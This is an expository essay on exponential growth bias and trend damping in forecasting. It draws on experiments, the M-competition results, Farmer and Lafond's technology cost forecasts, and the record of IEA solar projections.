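People often get growth rates from charts, which seem to make the bias worse. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 online participants in 43 countries three weekly counts of coronavirus cases from an unnamed country and asked them to predict the next two. The real data came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain. In the early phase of the outbreaks, the average number of cases was 1,540 in the fourth week and 9,189 in the fifth, but the median forecasts were 521 and 1,081. Participants who saw the counts as numbers underestimated significantly less than those who saw them on a graph. This agrees with Wagenaar and Sagaria's much earlier finding that people underestimate growth more from graphs than from lists of numbers.

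Real data made the task more like business forecasting than a textbook series would have, because participants had to judge whether the growth would continue. But Banerjee and colleagues chose countries where the virus had spread widely, so anyone who sensibly allowed for the chance that an outbreak would fade was bound to look biased. A test that used only the most successful companies would have the same flaw.

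A logarithmic scale shows exponential growth as a straight line, which should make it easier to judge, but earlier studies disagreed about whether it does. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the results differed because some studies asked people to read graphs and others asked them to make forecasts. They showed 95 Lithuanian students graphs of made-up daily case counts for three countries, with either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.

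The logarithmic scale made the graphs harder to read. One question was about a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on a logarithmic scale means roughly 300. 42% read it correctly, and many answered 500. On the ordinary scale 86% were right. But the students did better with the logarithmic scale when they had to choose which of two other countries a growing outbreak would come to resemble. 96% were right, compared with 60% with the ordinary scale. When they had to forecast a number, they guessed too low with the ordinary scale and too high with the logarithmic one.

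A logarithmic chart can replace one error with another. It makes a steady growth rate or a slowdown easy to see, but someone who extends the line still has to convert its height back into a number, which people find hard. For a company's revenue, it would be safer to read the growth rate off the chart and then calculate the future value.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also tried a two-slide lesson. With the ordinary scale, the correct forecast for the tenth day was 640. After the lesson, the average forecast rose from 414 to 615 among computer science students and from 282 to 406 among students of foreign languages. These are large improvements for so little teaching, but there was no comparison group without the lesson. Answering the same questions a second time could have helped the students, as could the extra labels and gridlines on their new graphs.

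### Falling costs and rising performance

The same technological progress can often appear as either a rising or a falling series. Moore's law, for instance, implies both more transistors per chip and a lower price per transistor. Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people extrapolate falling series better. They had in mind everyday examples of this kind, such as describing inflation by how many litres of petrol a dollar buys.

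In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, β is the share of the growth that a person perceives. The median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with the usual value of about 0.20 for rising numbers.

If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 5.7-fold in five years, and the cost of a given amount of computing falls to 18% of its starting level. Someone with typical values for rising series (β = 0.2, α = 1.1) would expect computing power per dollar to grow only 2.3-fold. With typical values for falling series (β = 0.65, α = 0.92), the same person would expect the cost to fall to 21%, equivalent to a 4.7-fold improvement. This is only an illustration, since nobody fitted the formula to forecasts of chips, but it suggests that forecasters could draw quite different conclusions from the same trend depending on whether they track price or performance.

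Timmers and Wagenaar thought falling series are easier to forecast because most of the change happens in the part people see. People then have to forecast only the short remaining distance to zero, whereas a rising series goes on to numbers far larger than any shown.

An experiment with graphs supports this. Twenty-seven students looked at pairs of curves and judged which would reach the edge of the picture first. In each pair, one curve started steeply and flattened out, while the other started flat and became steeper. Both always reached the edge at the same point, but students chose the curve that flattened out in 67% of the comparisons. The result was the same for rising and falling curves. The effect was strongest for sharply bent curves and absent for the gentlest ones.

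On a linear scale, however, the line on a chart of falling costs soon runs close to the bottom, where a drop from 18% of the original cost to 3% is barely visible, even though the product now costs a sixth as much. That drop could be the most important part of the trend for a company whose customers buy far more as the price falls.

### Warnings and smaller steps

Earlier researchers mostly found that explaining the bias did little to reduce it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports better results from two experiments with American participants in March 2020. In one, some participants read three sentences before estimating recent case numbers, explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than those of participants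 who had read nothing, but still did not fully match it.

The American warning came before the task and included the doubling time, which the comparison group did not have. The warned participants may have benefited more from that number than from being told about the bias. This result therefore may not contradict the Swiss one, where students knew about the bias and still had it.

In the second experiment, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Some answered directly. Others first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the participants who answered directly. Both groups had the same information, so the steps themselves must have made the difference here.

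But working in steps or using a spreadsheet helps only with compounding a known rate. Wagenaar's participants had to work out the rate themselves, and they still estimated too low when they extended a series one year at a time.

### From students to professional forecasters

Evidence on whether expertise helps is thin and mixed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues conclude from earlier research that expertise makes little or no difference to the bias, though they also cite Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene's finding that people with more mathematical knowledge underestimate less. In their own experiment, the computer science students did no better than the language students before the lesson, but were more confident. Another study they cite found that even professional ecologists read graphs less accurately with logarithmic scales than with ordinary ones.

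Experience of rapid growth does not reliably reduce the bias, though it seemed to help Keren's Israeli participants. Banerjee and colleagues found that participants whose countries already had more than a thousand coronavirus cases made larger errors than those whose countries had fewer than a hundred. They could not explain this, but speculated that hope or optimism might play a part.

The epidemic questions also produce larger errors than an ordinary company forecast would, because they covered up to ten doublings. A company that grows 40% a year for five years doubles about two and a half times, ending up 5.4 times as large. A linear forecast gives 3 times, which is a serious error but much smaller than answering 15,000 when the correct answer is a million. The epidemic questions are a closer comparison for companies that triple every year.

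Experiments on technology seem to be scarce. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, a University of Kansas press release from April 2024, describes two experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner with several hundred Americans. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of the bias, and that people reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding may matter more for professionals, because calculating growth in a spreadsheet doesn't prevent that error. But the questions concerned a future decades away, so nobody can yet compare the answers with what happened, and calling them too low requires assuming a particular rate of progress.

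The release also illustrates how hard it is to check large numbers by intuition. It quotes Meikle saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". The true amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

In professional forecasts, then, the bias more plausibly enters through the growth rates analysts choose. An analyst might enter 40% a year for a decade, see revenue grow 29-fold, find that absurd, and lower the later rates until the total looks reasonable. If the analyst's sense of what is reasonable comes from the same intuition these experiments measured, the forecast will be too low even though the arithmetic is correct. But lowering the rates could equally be good judgement, since few companies grow that fast for that long. None of these experiments observed analysts choosing growth rates, so they don't show which is more common.

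## Telling the bias from a reasonable expectation of slowdown

Suppose a company's revenue has just tripled to $100 million, and two forecasters both predict $700 million in three years. The first believes revenue will keep tripling but mistakenly adds $200 million each year instead of compounding. The second compounds correctly but expects growth to slow, with revenue multiplying by 3 in the first year, 1.67 in the second and 1.4 in the third.

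| Years ahead | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Tripling, compounded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $500 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $700 million | $700 million | $2,700 million |

The two forecasts are identical in every year, so comparing them with the results can't show which forecaster has the bias. Both are equally wrong if revenue reaches $2.7 billion, and both look equally accurate if it reaches $700 million, even though the first forecaster got there by mistake.

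### Questions that separate the two forecasters

The simplest way to tell the two forecasters apart is to ask what growth rate they expect in the third year. The first answers 200% and the second 40%. Asking only for the expected level doesn't distinguish them, because both say $700 million. The first forecaster's level is inconsistent with their growth rate, so with a calculator they would raise it to $2.7 billion, while the second would keep the same forecast.

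The second forecaster should also be able to say why growth will slow. For example, most of the likely customers may already have bought the product, or rivals may be cutting prices. The first forecaster has no such reason, but could invent one after learning that $700 million implies a slowdown. It is therefore better to ask forecasters about growth rates before telling them what their forecasts imply.

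Revisions are another clue when nobody can question the forecasters. Suppose revenue reaches $300 million after a year, as both predicted. The second forecaster still expects $500 million the year after. The first now adds 200% of $300 million and raises the forecast to $900 million. A large upward revision after a year that matched the forecast suggests a compounding error, though forecasters also revise for many other reasons.

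### Why people damp trends

People's forecasts tend to fall below upward trends and above downward ones. In this pattern, called trend damping, people expect a trend to continue more weakly than it has so far. In an early study, *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), Lawrence and Makridakis compared the forecasts of 350 MBA students with those from a simple regression. They thought damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

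*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested three explanations for damping. People might start from the latest value and adjust too little for the trend. They might pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen during the experiment, which would make damping partly a product of the experiment. Or they might have learned from life that growth tends to fade.

In the first experiment, Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 662 people who, acting as company advisers, saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and predicted the next eight. As expected, the forecasts for most of the steeper curves were too low. But for curves that were already flattening out, people forecast too much further growth. In a second experiment, participants were paid for accuracy and still forecast too much growth for gently rising straight lines. The first explanation, that people adjust too little,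 can't account for forecasts that rise too steeply.

The results fit the second explanation better, because people gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other curves in their session were steeper. Harvey and Reimers infer that when people forecast sales for several products in a row, the earlier products influence their later forecasts. If so, an analyst who mostly follows companies growing 5% a year might forecast too sharp a slowdown for an exceptionally fast-growing one.

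In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, to test whether seeing other curves fully explained the errors. The 965 people in the analysis still forecast too low for straight and accelerating trends and too high for flattening ones. They must have brought some expectation with them, and Harvey and Reimers conclude that it comes from living in a world where growth usually slows. That would also explain why Israelis made smaller errors than Canadians in Keren's inflation experiment.

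The third experiment is good evidence that people expect growth to slow, but weaker evidence of why they expect it, because nobody measured what trends the participants had encountered before. It also does not show that people damp their forecasts by the right amount. Even the steepest curve in the first experiment would have risen only about a third over the eight forecasts, so we can learn little from the results about companies that triple.

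Expecting growth to slow can be a sensible habit, but it doesn't make every low answer correct. Keren's participants knew that inflation would stay at 70%, so their low answers were wrong even if that habit explains them.

In the third experiment, forecasts were higher when the graph's numbers were labeled as profits than when they were labeled as losses, and the gap was larger for forecasts further into the future. This could reflect optimism, or a belief that managers will act to reverse a bad trend. Either would partly offset damping when someone forecasts the revenue of a company they admire.

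### How statistical methods damp a trend

Statisticians also damp trends on purpose. In the 1980s Everette Gardner worked on inventory forecasts for the US Navy, where demand for spare parts kept falling short of predictions. With Ed McKenzie, he developed a method that lets a trend fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, start from two running estimates, the current level ℓ and the current trend b, which is the amount added per period. The forecast for h periods ahead is

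ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

The damping parameter φ normally lies between 0 and 1. The forecast is a straight line with slope b at φ = 1 and flat at φ = 0. In between, each increase is φ times the one before, and the forecasts approach a ceiling of ℓ + b × φ/(1 − φ). If the level ℓ is 100, the trend b is 10 and φ is 0.9, the first three forecasts are 109, 117.1 and 124.4, and the ceiling is 190.

A computer chooses the φ that would have given the smallest squared errors when forecasting past data one period ahead. A steady trend produces a value near 1, and an erratic one produces a lower value. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods a trend lasts before it changes. That is nine periods at φ = 0.9 but only one at φ = 0.5, where Gardner thinks extrapolating any trend would be foolish.

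This formula damps a straight line, so even with φ = 1 it would badly underestimate a company that keeps tripling. Another version damps the growth factor g instead. Qiu's *Holt*, the manual page for a forecasting program, gives this version's forecast as the level multiplied by g to the power φ + φ² + … + φʰ. For the company that has just tripled, a φ of 0.76 gives yearly growth factors of about 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6, which multiply to 7. The resulting forecast is $700 million, the same as that of the forecaster who can't compound, even though the formula compounds correctly.

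Forecasters disagree about how well this version works. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* reports encouraging results on monthly data. But OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, part of an online forecasting textbook, leaves out all methods with a multiplicative trend because they tend to forecast poorly.

### Results from forecasting competitions

Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis has run competitions, such as M1 and M3, to compare forecasting methods on large collections of real-world time series. The organisers hold back the last part of each series and score the forecasts against it.

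Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series from the first competition, which included sales of companies and industries as well as economic and population figures. Damping reduced the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The improvement was small one period ahead (8.7% to 8.3%) and larger twelve periods ahead (19.9% to 16.7%). The twelve-period forecasts were all for monthly series, so they reached only one year ahead.

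In a sample of 111 of these series, the benefit came from quarterly and monthly data, whose trends were erratic. Most of the yearly series had strong trends. For about 80% of them the best-fitting φ left the trend undamped, and overall the damped method did about as well as the straight line.

A rival system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped every series, however strong its trend. It usually had the smallest median error in the competition, but it made a few extremely large errors. Gardner and McKenzie found that its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series really had a strong trend.

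Damping also improved accuracy in the M3 competition, which had 3,003 series. Gardner and McKenzie fitted their method to these series in *Why the damped trend works* (2011). The best fit damped the trend in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. Damping was again less common in yearly series (71% or 57%) than in monthly ones (93% or 78%). The most accurate method in the competition, Theta, also reduces the trend, extending each series with half the slope of a straight line fitted through it.

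*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) draws on a forecasting competition with 100,000 time series. It puts "dampen trends/growth rates" first among its principles for economic forecasting. It also reproduces the main features of the yearly data with simulated series that grew about 3% a year on average. A series growing at that rate takes 23 years to double, while a company that triples every year doubles in less than eight months, so the M4 results give little guidance on how much to damp a forecast of its growth.

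The simulations suggest that a forecast's accuracy depends on which quantity the method damps. When Castle and colleagues raised average growth from 3% to 5%, the error of the Theta method rose from 16.6% to 22.4%. The error of their own method, which damps growth rates and averages several forecasts, rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

If growth follows an S-curve, a forecaster would like to know where it levels off. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic one:

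x(t) = K / (1 + 2^((m − t)/d))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (when the quantity reaches half the ceiling), and d is the doubling time at the start. Long before the midpoint, the power of 2 is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference, so the formula is nearly K × 2^((t − m)/d), which is ordinary exponential growth.

Doubling K and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this early expression unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling with an early midpoint about as well as a high ceiling with a later one. The table compares two S-curves that start at 1 and have the same initial doubling time.

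| Doubling times from the start | Exponential growth | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 227 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 677 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 1,344 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 1,885 |

After five doubling times, the two S-curves differ by only 1.5%, which the ordinary ups and downs of a company's sales would easily hide. The S-curve with the lower ceiling reaches its midpoint after about 10 doubling times and the other after about 11.

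On a logistic curve, the growth rate starts to fall before the midpoint, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. But a company that began by tripling every year is still growing at a pace of about 2.7-fold a year when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and losing one customer could cause the same dip.

If the market were twice as large as an analyst believes, such a company would reach its midpoint less than eight months later than the analyst expects. If it were ten times as large, the delay would be about two years. An analyst can therefore be badly wrong about the size of the market and still be nearly right about when growth slows. Eventual revenue is much harder to predict, because it doubles when the ceiling doubles. Analysts have to look outside the revenue series for evidence about the ceiling, such as the number of potential customers and how much they spend now.

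The logistic formula also assumes a fixed ceiling. The ceiling may change if the company launches new products, or if a new technology replaces the old one, as Kurzweil argued for computing.

### When damping is wise and when it fails

A forecaster usually studies a company or technology because it has grown unusually fast. Some of that growth may have come from luck or a one-time change, and companies often fail to sustain it. The rest of the growth will eventually reach a limit, and even a much higher limit may not delay the slowdown for long. A forecaster who damps the trend allows for all this without knowing what will slow the growth or exactly when.

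Practical forecasting supports this. Gardner cites Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes*, which reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars advised readers to reduce any trend estimate and to be most suspicious of forecasts of accelerating growth, which had led to the largest errors. In the Navy's inventory system, straight-line trends consistently overestimated demand, but damped trends let the Navy hold 7% less stock, worth $30 million, than forecasts with no trend.

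The case against damping is that some trends last, and even mild damping then causes very large errors over long periods. Transistor counts, for example, doubled about every two years. A forecaster in 1971 who applied a yearly φ of 0.9 to the growth factor would have predicted 7.6-fold growth over ten years, compared with 32-fold from a steady trend. The predicted growth would never have exceeded 23-fold over any period. Even with φ at 0.99, the forecast for 2021 would have been only about 770,000-fold, while the actual increase was about 25 million-fold.

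Gardner recommends trying a damped trend first, but accepts that it may forecast too low for strongly trending series. He also rejects a rule to damp heavily whenever forecasting further ahead than the data go back. Airlines, for example, often asked him to forecast how many frequent-flyer miles customers would redeem. Mergers and policy changes had made most past data irrelevant, but there were strong reasons to expect growth over the whole forecast period.

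However, transistor counts are an easy example to pick in hindsight. Nobody in 1971 knew that this trend would last 50 years, and the same forecaster would have had to forecast many other trends that soon faded. A record of steady growth before the forecast, or a good explanation of why the growth should continue, would justify lighter damping.

On balance, the competitions are good evidence for damping erratic series, especially slow-growing ones. They do not justify heavy damping of a technology trend that has been steady for decades, and fitting φ to such a trend would give a value near 1. A company with two or three years of rapid growth is harder to forecast, because its history is too short to estimate φ reliably. The forecast then depends mostly on the forecaster's beliefs about the company's market, so two well-informed people can disagree widely without either making a mathematical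 mistake.

### A test for exponential growth bias

To judge real forecasts, one has to separate a misjudged growth rate from miscalculated compounding. Let C be the level that the forecaster's own expected growth rates compound to. The total error then splits into two factors:

result ÷ forecast = (result ÷ C) × (C ÷ forecast)

The first factor measures how far the forecaster misjudged growth. The second measures how far the forecast falls short of the forecaster's own assumptions, and only the second can show exponential growth bias. In the table, a company with revenue of $100 million triples three times and reaches $2.7 billion. The third forecaster expects revenue to double every year but projects that growth as a straight line.

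| Expected yearly growth factors | C | Forecast | Error from the growth rate | Error from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | $2,700 million | $700 million | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3, 1.67, 1.4 | $700 million | $700 million | 3.9 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | $800 million | $400 million | 3.4 | 2 |

An error counts as exponential growth bias here only if there is evidence, apart from the forecast itself, of the growth rates the forecaster expected over the whole period, and the forecast is below what those rates compound to. Without that evidence, a low forecast could come from either the bias or a reasonable expectation that growth would slow. Even with it, a single low forecast could be a slip, so calling the bias systematic requires many forecasts that err mostly in this direction.

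The second factor does not depend on the result, so researchers can look for the bias before anyone knows how the company did. A biased forecast can also be too high. If the first forecaster predicts $700 million and revenue reaches only $500 million, the forecaster has still compounded incorrectly, but overestimated growth rates by enough to outweigh that error.

A forecast made in a spreadsheet will nearly always pass a check of its arithmetic, even if the analyst lowered the growth rates because the correct total looked absurd. Showing that the bias led to the lower rates requires an earlier draft or the analyst's own account, along with some sign that the change wasn't prompted by new information about the company or its market. Published forecasts rarely include any of this evidence.

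## How regular technology trends are, and how forecasts of them have fared

The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. In the following decades, nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars).

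The second premise of the argument about companies is that many technology trends stay exponential over the period of a forecast. Solar cells support this premise and nuclear power counts against it, so examples alone can't show whether it's true. A fairer test is to check how well past trends would have predicted each technology in a large set.

### Forecasting from past costs

Farmer and Lafond ran such a test in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, milk and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

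They work with the logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a constant subtraction each year. If y is the logarithm of cost, their model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A shock has a lasting effect because the next year's change starts from the new cost. Someone who instead fits a straight line through the logarithms expects the cost to return to the line after an unusual year.

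To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes over the last m years. This gives an estimate of μ, which they add to the latest value once for each year ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways: new shocks accumulate, and the estimate of μ may be off. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the new shocks, each of which adds K². The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which is typically K/√m. That error repeats every year, so its total grows in proportion to τ, and the square of the total grows in proportion to τ².

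With 33 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the bracket comes to 10 + 3 = 13. With five years of data it is 10 + 20 = 30, and most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. A few years of fast growth are therefore a poor guide to the next decade, even if the underlying growth rate never changes.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. For each year, they fitted the model to the previous six years of costs and forecast every later year on record, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, probably because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ to account for this and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. The resulting fit is less impressive than it looks, because averaging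 the estimates of θ for individual technologies gave only about 0.25.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

Most of the trends were also much slower than Moore's law. Costs fell by 30% or more a year for only five of the 53 technologies: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Costs of the other 48 fell by no more than about 12% a year. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, because K tended to rise with the rate of improvement.

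### A worked forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, the panels without their installation. They had 33 yearly changes in price, with a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and a K of 0.15. Starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013, and allowing for shocks that spill over, their formula gives these forecasts:

| Year | Central forecast | Range of two standard deviations (about 95%) |
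|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond's central forecast is that solar module prices will fall by more than four-fifths by 2030, but the highest price in their forecast range is about 60 times the lowest. They estimate about a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is wide partly because solar prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s.

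Even so, the forecast is useful for comparing technologies. Suppose a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. Solar would then have an even chance of undercutting it by about 2024. It is reasonable to conclude from these results that the trend will probably continue, but they don't allow anyone to predict the exact price in 2030.

### Experience curves

The method above treats progress as something that comes with time. The experience curve links it to production instead. It goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright, and is also called Wright's law. Unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the curve is

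yₜ = y₀ + ω × xₜ

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2 to the power ω. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated an ω of −0.38 for solar modules, which means that each doubling cut the price by 23%.

Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, again fitting it to six years of data at a time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. Its errors were usually close to those of the simple time trend, in both size and direction. The experience curve did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. It also had an advantage because the test used actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has.

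The two methods agree because production tends to grow exponentially. Cumulative production of solar modules grew about 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. A 23% fall in price per doubling is then about 11% a year, and a time trend fitted to the prices also gives 11%. In general, if the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a steady amount r each year, the experience curve becomes a time trend with a drift of ω × r. The cost data then can't show whether time or production is responsible.

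Ups and downs in production could separate the two, but adding up all past production smooths most of them out. By Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth rate of production.

A curve fitted to performance and cumulative production can be misleading, as the data for milk show. Milk production grew less than 1% a year, while the industry's performance improved by about 2% a year. The fitted curve therefore implies an improvement equivalent to an 83% cost cut each time cumulative production doubles, and a doubling takes about a century at that pace. It seems much more likely that dairy farming improved for reasons other than cumulative production.

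The difference between the methods would matter if production stopped growing. If solar production had grown at its historical pace and then stayed level for ten years, the time trend, with the numbers above, would predict a 70% fall in prices over those ten years, while the experience curve would predict only 45%. A government considering subsidies would also want to know whether extra production lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues warn that nobody has established this, and lower prices can also increase production by attracting buyers.

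Anyone who forecasts costs with an experience curve first has to forecast production, which is often harder, as the record for solar power shows.

### Trend extrapolation and expert judgement

Experts have also been too optimistic about progress. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Neither study compared trend forecasts with expert forecasts for the same technologies and dates, so they don't show which is better in general. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both kinds of forecast. They say their own method's main advantage is that its past errors are known, while experts may have interests in the outcome or copy one another.

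They also extrapolated the growth of solar production, though with less confidence, because production seemed more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend. Their simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050.

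The extrapolation now looks far too high. Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so solar's share of all energy was under 2%. Even if the 20% had referred to electricity, solar's share would have to grow 2.5-fold in two years, but solar output grew only 27% in 2025. The IEA's scenario, however, looks too low, because solar's share of electricity only has to double to reach 16%, and solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

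### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The IEA's solar projections have become a standard example of experts missing exponential growth. A review of the agency's main yearly report since 1993 found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Hannam's *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (2026) reports on a new book about the same subject.

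In early 2016, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's 2018 baseline scenario had yearly additions declining until 2035. Additions in 2018 were around 100 GW.

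Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The same year, BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021, which it later raised to 160 to 209 GW.

The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

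| Date of projection | Forecaster | Projected additions per year | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | IEA | 50 GW | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Late 2018 | IEA, baseline scenario | about 100 GW, then declining | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | Wood Mackenzie | at most 125 GW through 2024 | 540 GW in 2024 |
| October 2025 | IEA | nearly 600 GW in 2025 | 605 GW in 2025 |

By the test in the previous section, the IEA's error lay in the growth rate it assumed. Its projections look just like linearisation, because total capacity rises in a straight line if the world adds the same amount every year. But the agency used a detailed model, and nothing suggests that its staff expected steady percentage growth and then failed to compound it.

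That rate seems to have come from assumptions about policy. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined the agency's 2017 and 2018 reports in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but left the flat trend after it almost unchanged. Scenarios with more supportive policies had far more solar. In the 2017 report, renewing policies due to expire nearly doubled projected yearly installations by 2040. Koomey inferred that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, reason that solar grew.

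Koomey thought this was inconsistent. Even 100 GW a year for two decades would add a great deal to cumulative production, and solar costs had historically fallen 20% to 25% with each doubling. Cheaper panels should sell better even without new policies. He suspected that the model also arbitrarily limited how much solar power a grid could take, as an American government model had once done for wind, but he had no direct evidence.

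The IEA replies that its long-range scenarios explore what follows from a given set of policies and are not predictions. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of its 2025 outlook, presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". In one, based only on policies already in force, yearly solar additions stall at about 540 GW until 2035.

This is a fair defence against critics who only compare a scenario with the result. If governments adopt new policies, a projection based on the old ones may be right about what would have happened without them. But it doesn't answer Koomey's objection that flat installations don't follow from constant policies.

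It also doesn't cover the agency's separate reports on renewables, because IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2026) calls the figures in that series forecasts. These were often too low as well. In 2021, the agency raised its forecast of that year's renewable additions to nearly 40% above its May 2020 forecast, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021). The earlier forecast had assumed that the pandemic would do much more damage. By December 2022, the agency expected 76% more renewable growth over five years than it had two years before, as Gabbatiss (2022) found in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. The agency attributed its latest increase to policies that governments had introduced after Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel prices soared, so policy explains part of the error even in the forecasts.

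More recently, in October 2025, the agency lowered its outlook for solar growth from 2025 to 2030, citing slowdowns in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). China accounted for 61% of the solar capacity added in 2025, so global forecasts depend heavily on what the Chinese government does.

In November 2026, the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, almost exactly what the world added in 2025. Annual additions had grown by roughly 29% a year between 2018 and 2025. If that pace resumed, the world would add about 2,800 GW in 2031 alone.

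The new flat forecast could be right even though the agency's earlier forecasts were too pessimistic for two decades. Growth had already slowed to 12% in 2025, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that additions of all renewables together fell in 2026.

### The 900,000 mobile phones

People often make the same point with a story about mobile phones. Around 1980, the telephone company AT&T supposedly asked the consultancy McKinsey how many there would be in 2000. McKinsey answered 900,000, and AT&T stayed out of the market.

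The versions differ on what the forecast covered and who made it. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies it to the United States, which had 109 million users in 2000. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, applies it to the whole world. *Wayne Perry* (2004), notes on a talk about wireless communications, reports that AT&T itself forecast up to one million subscribers and that the actual number was 97 million.

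The forecast of 900,000 cellular subscribers in the United States by the start of the 21st century probably came from AT&T, but McKinsey's part in it is unconfirmed. The best source is a company history, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*. It recounts that in 1981 the cable television operator Craig McCaw came across the forecast in projections AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. It doesn't mention McKinsey. None of the retellings quotes the filing or McKinsey's report, and no copy of the report seems to be public.

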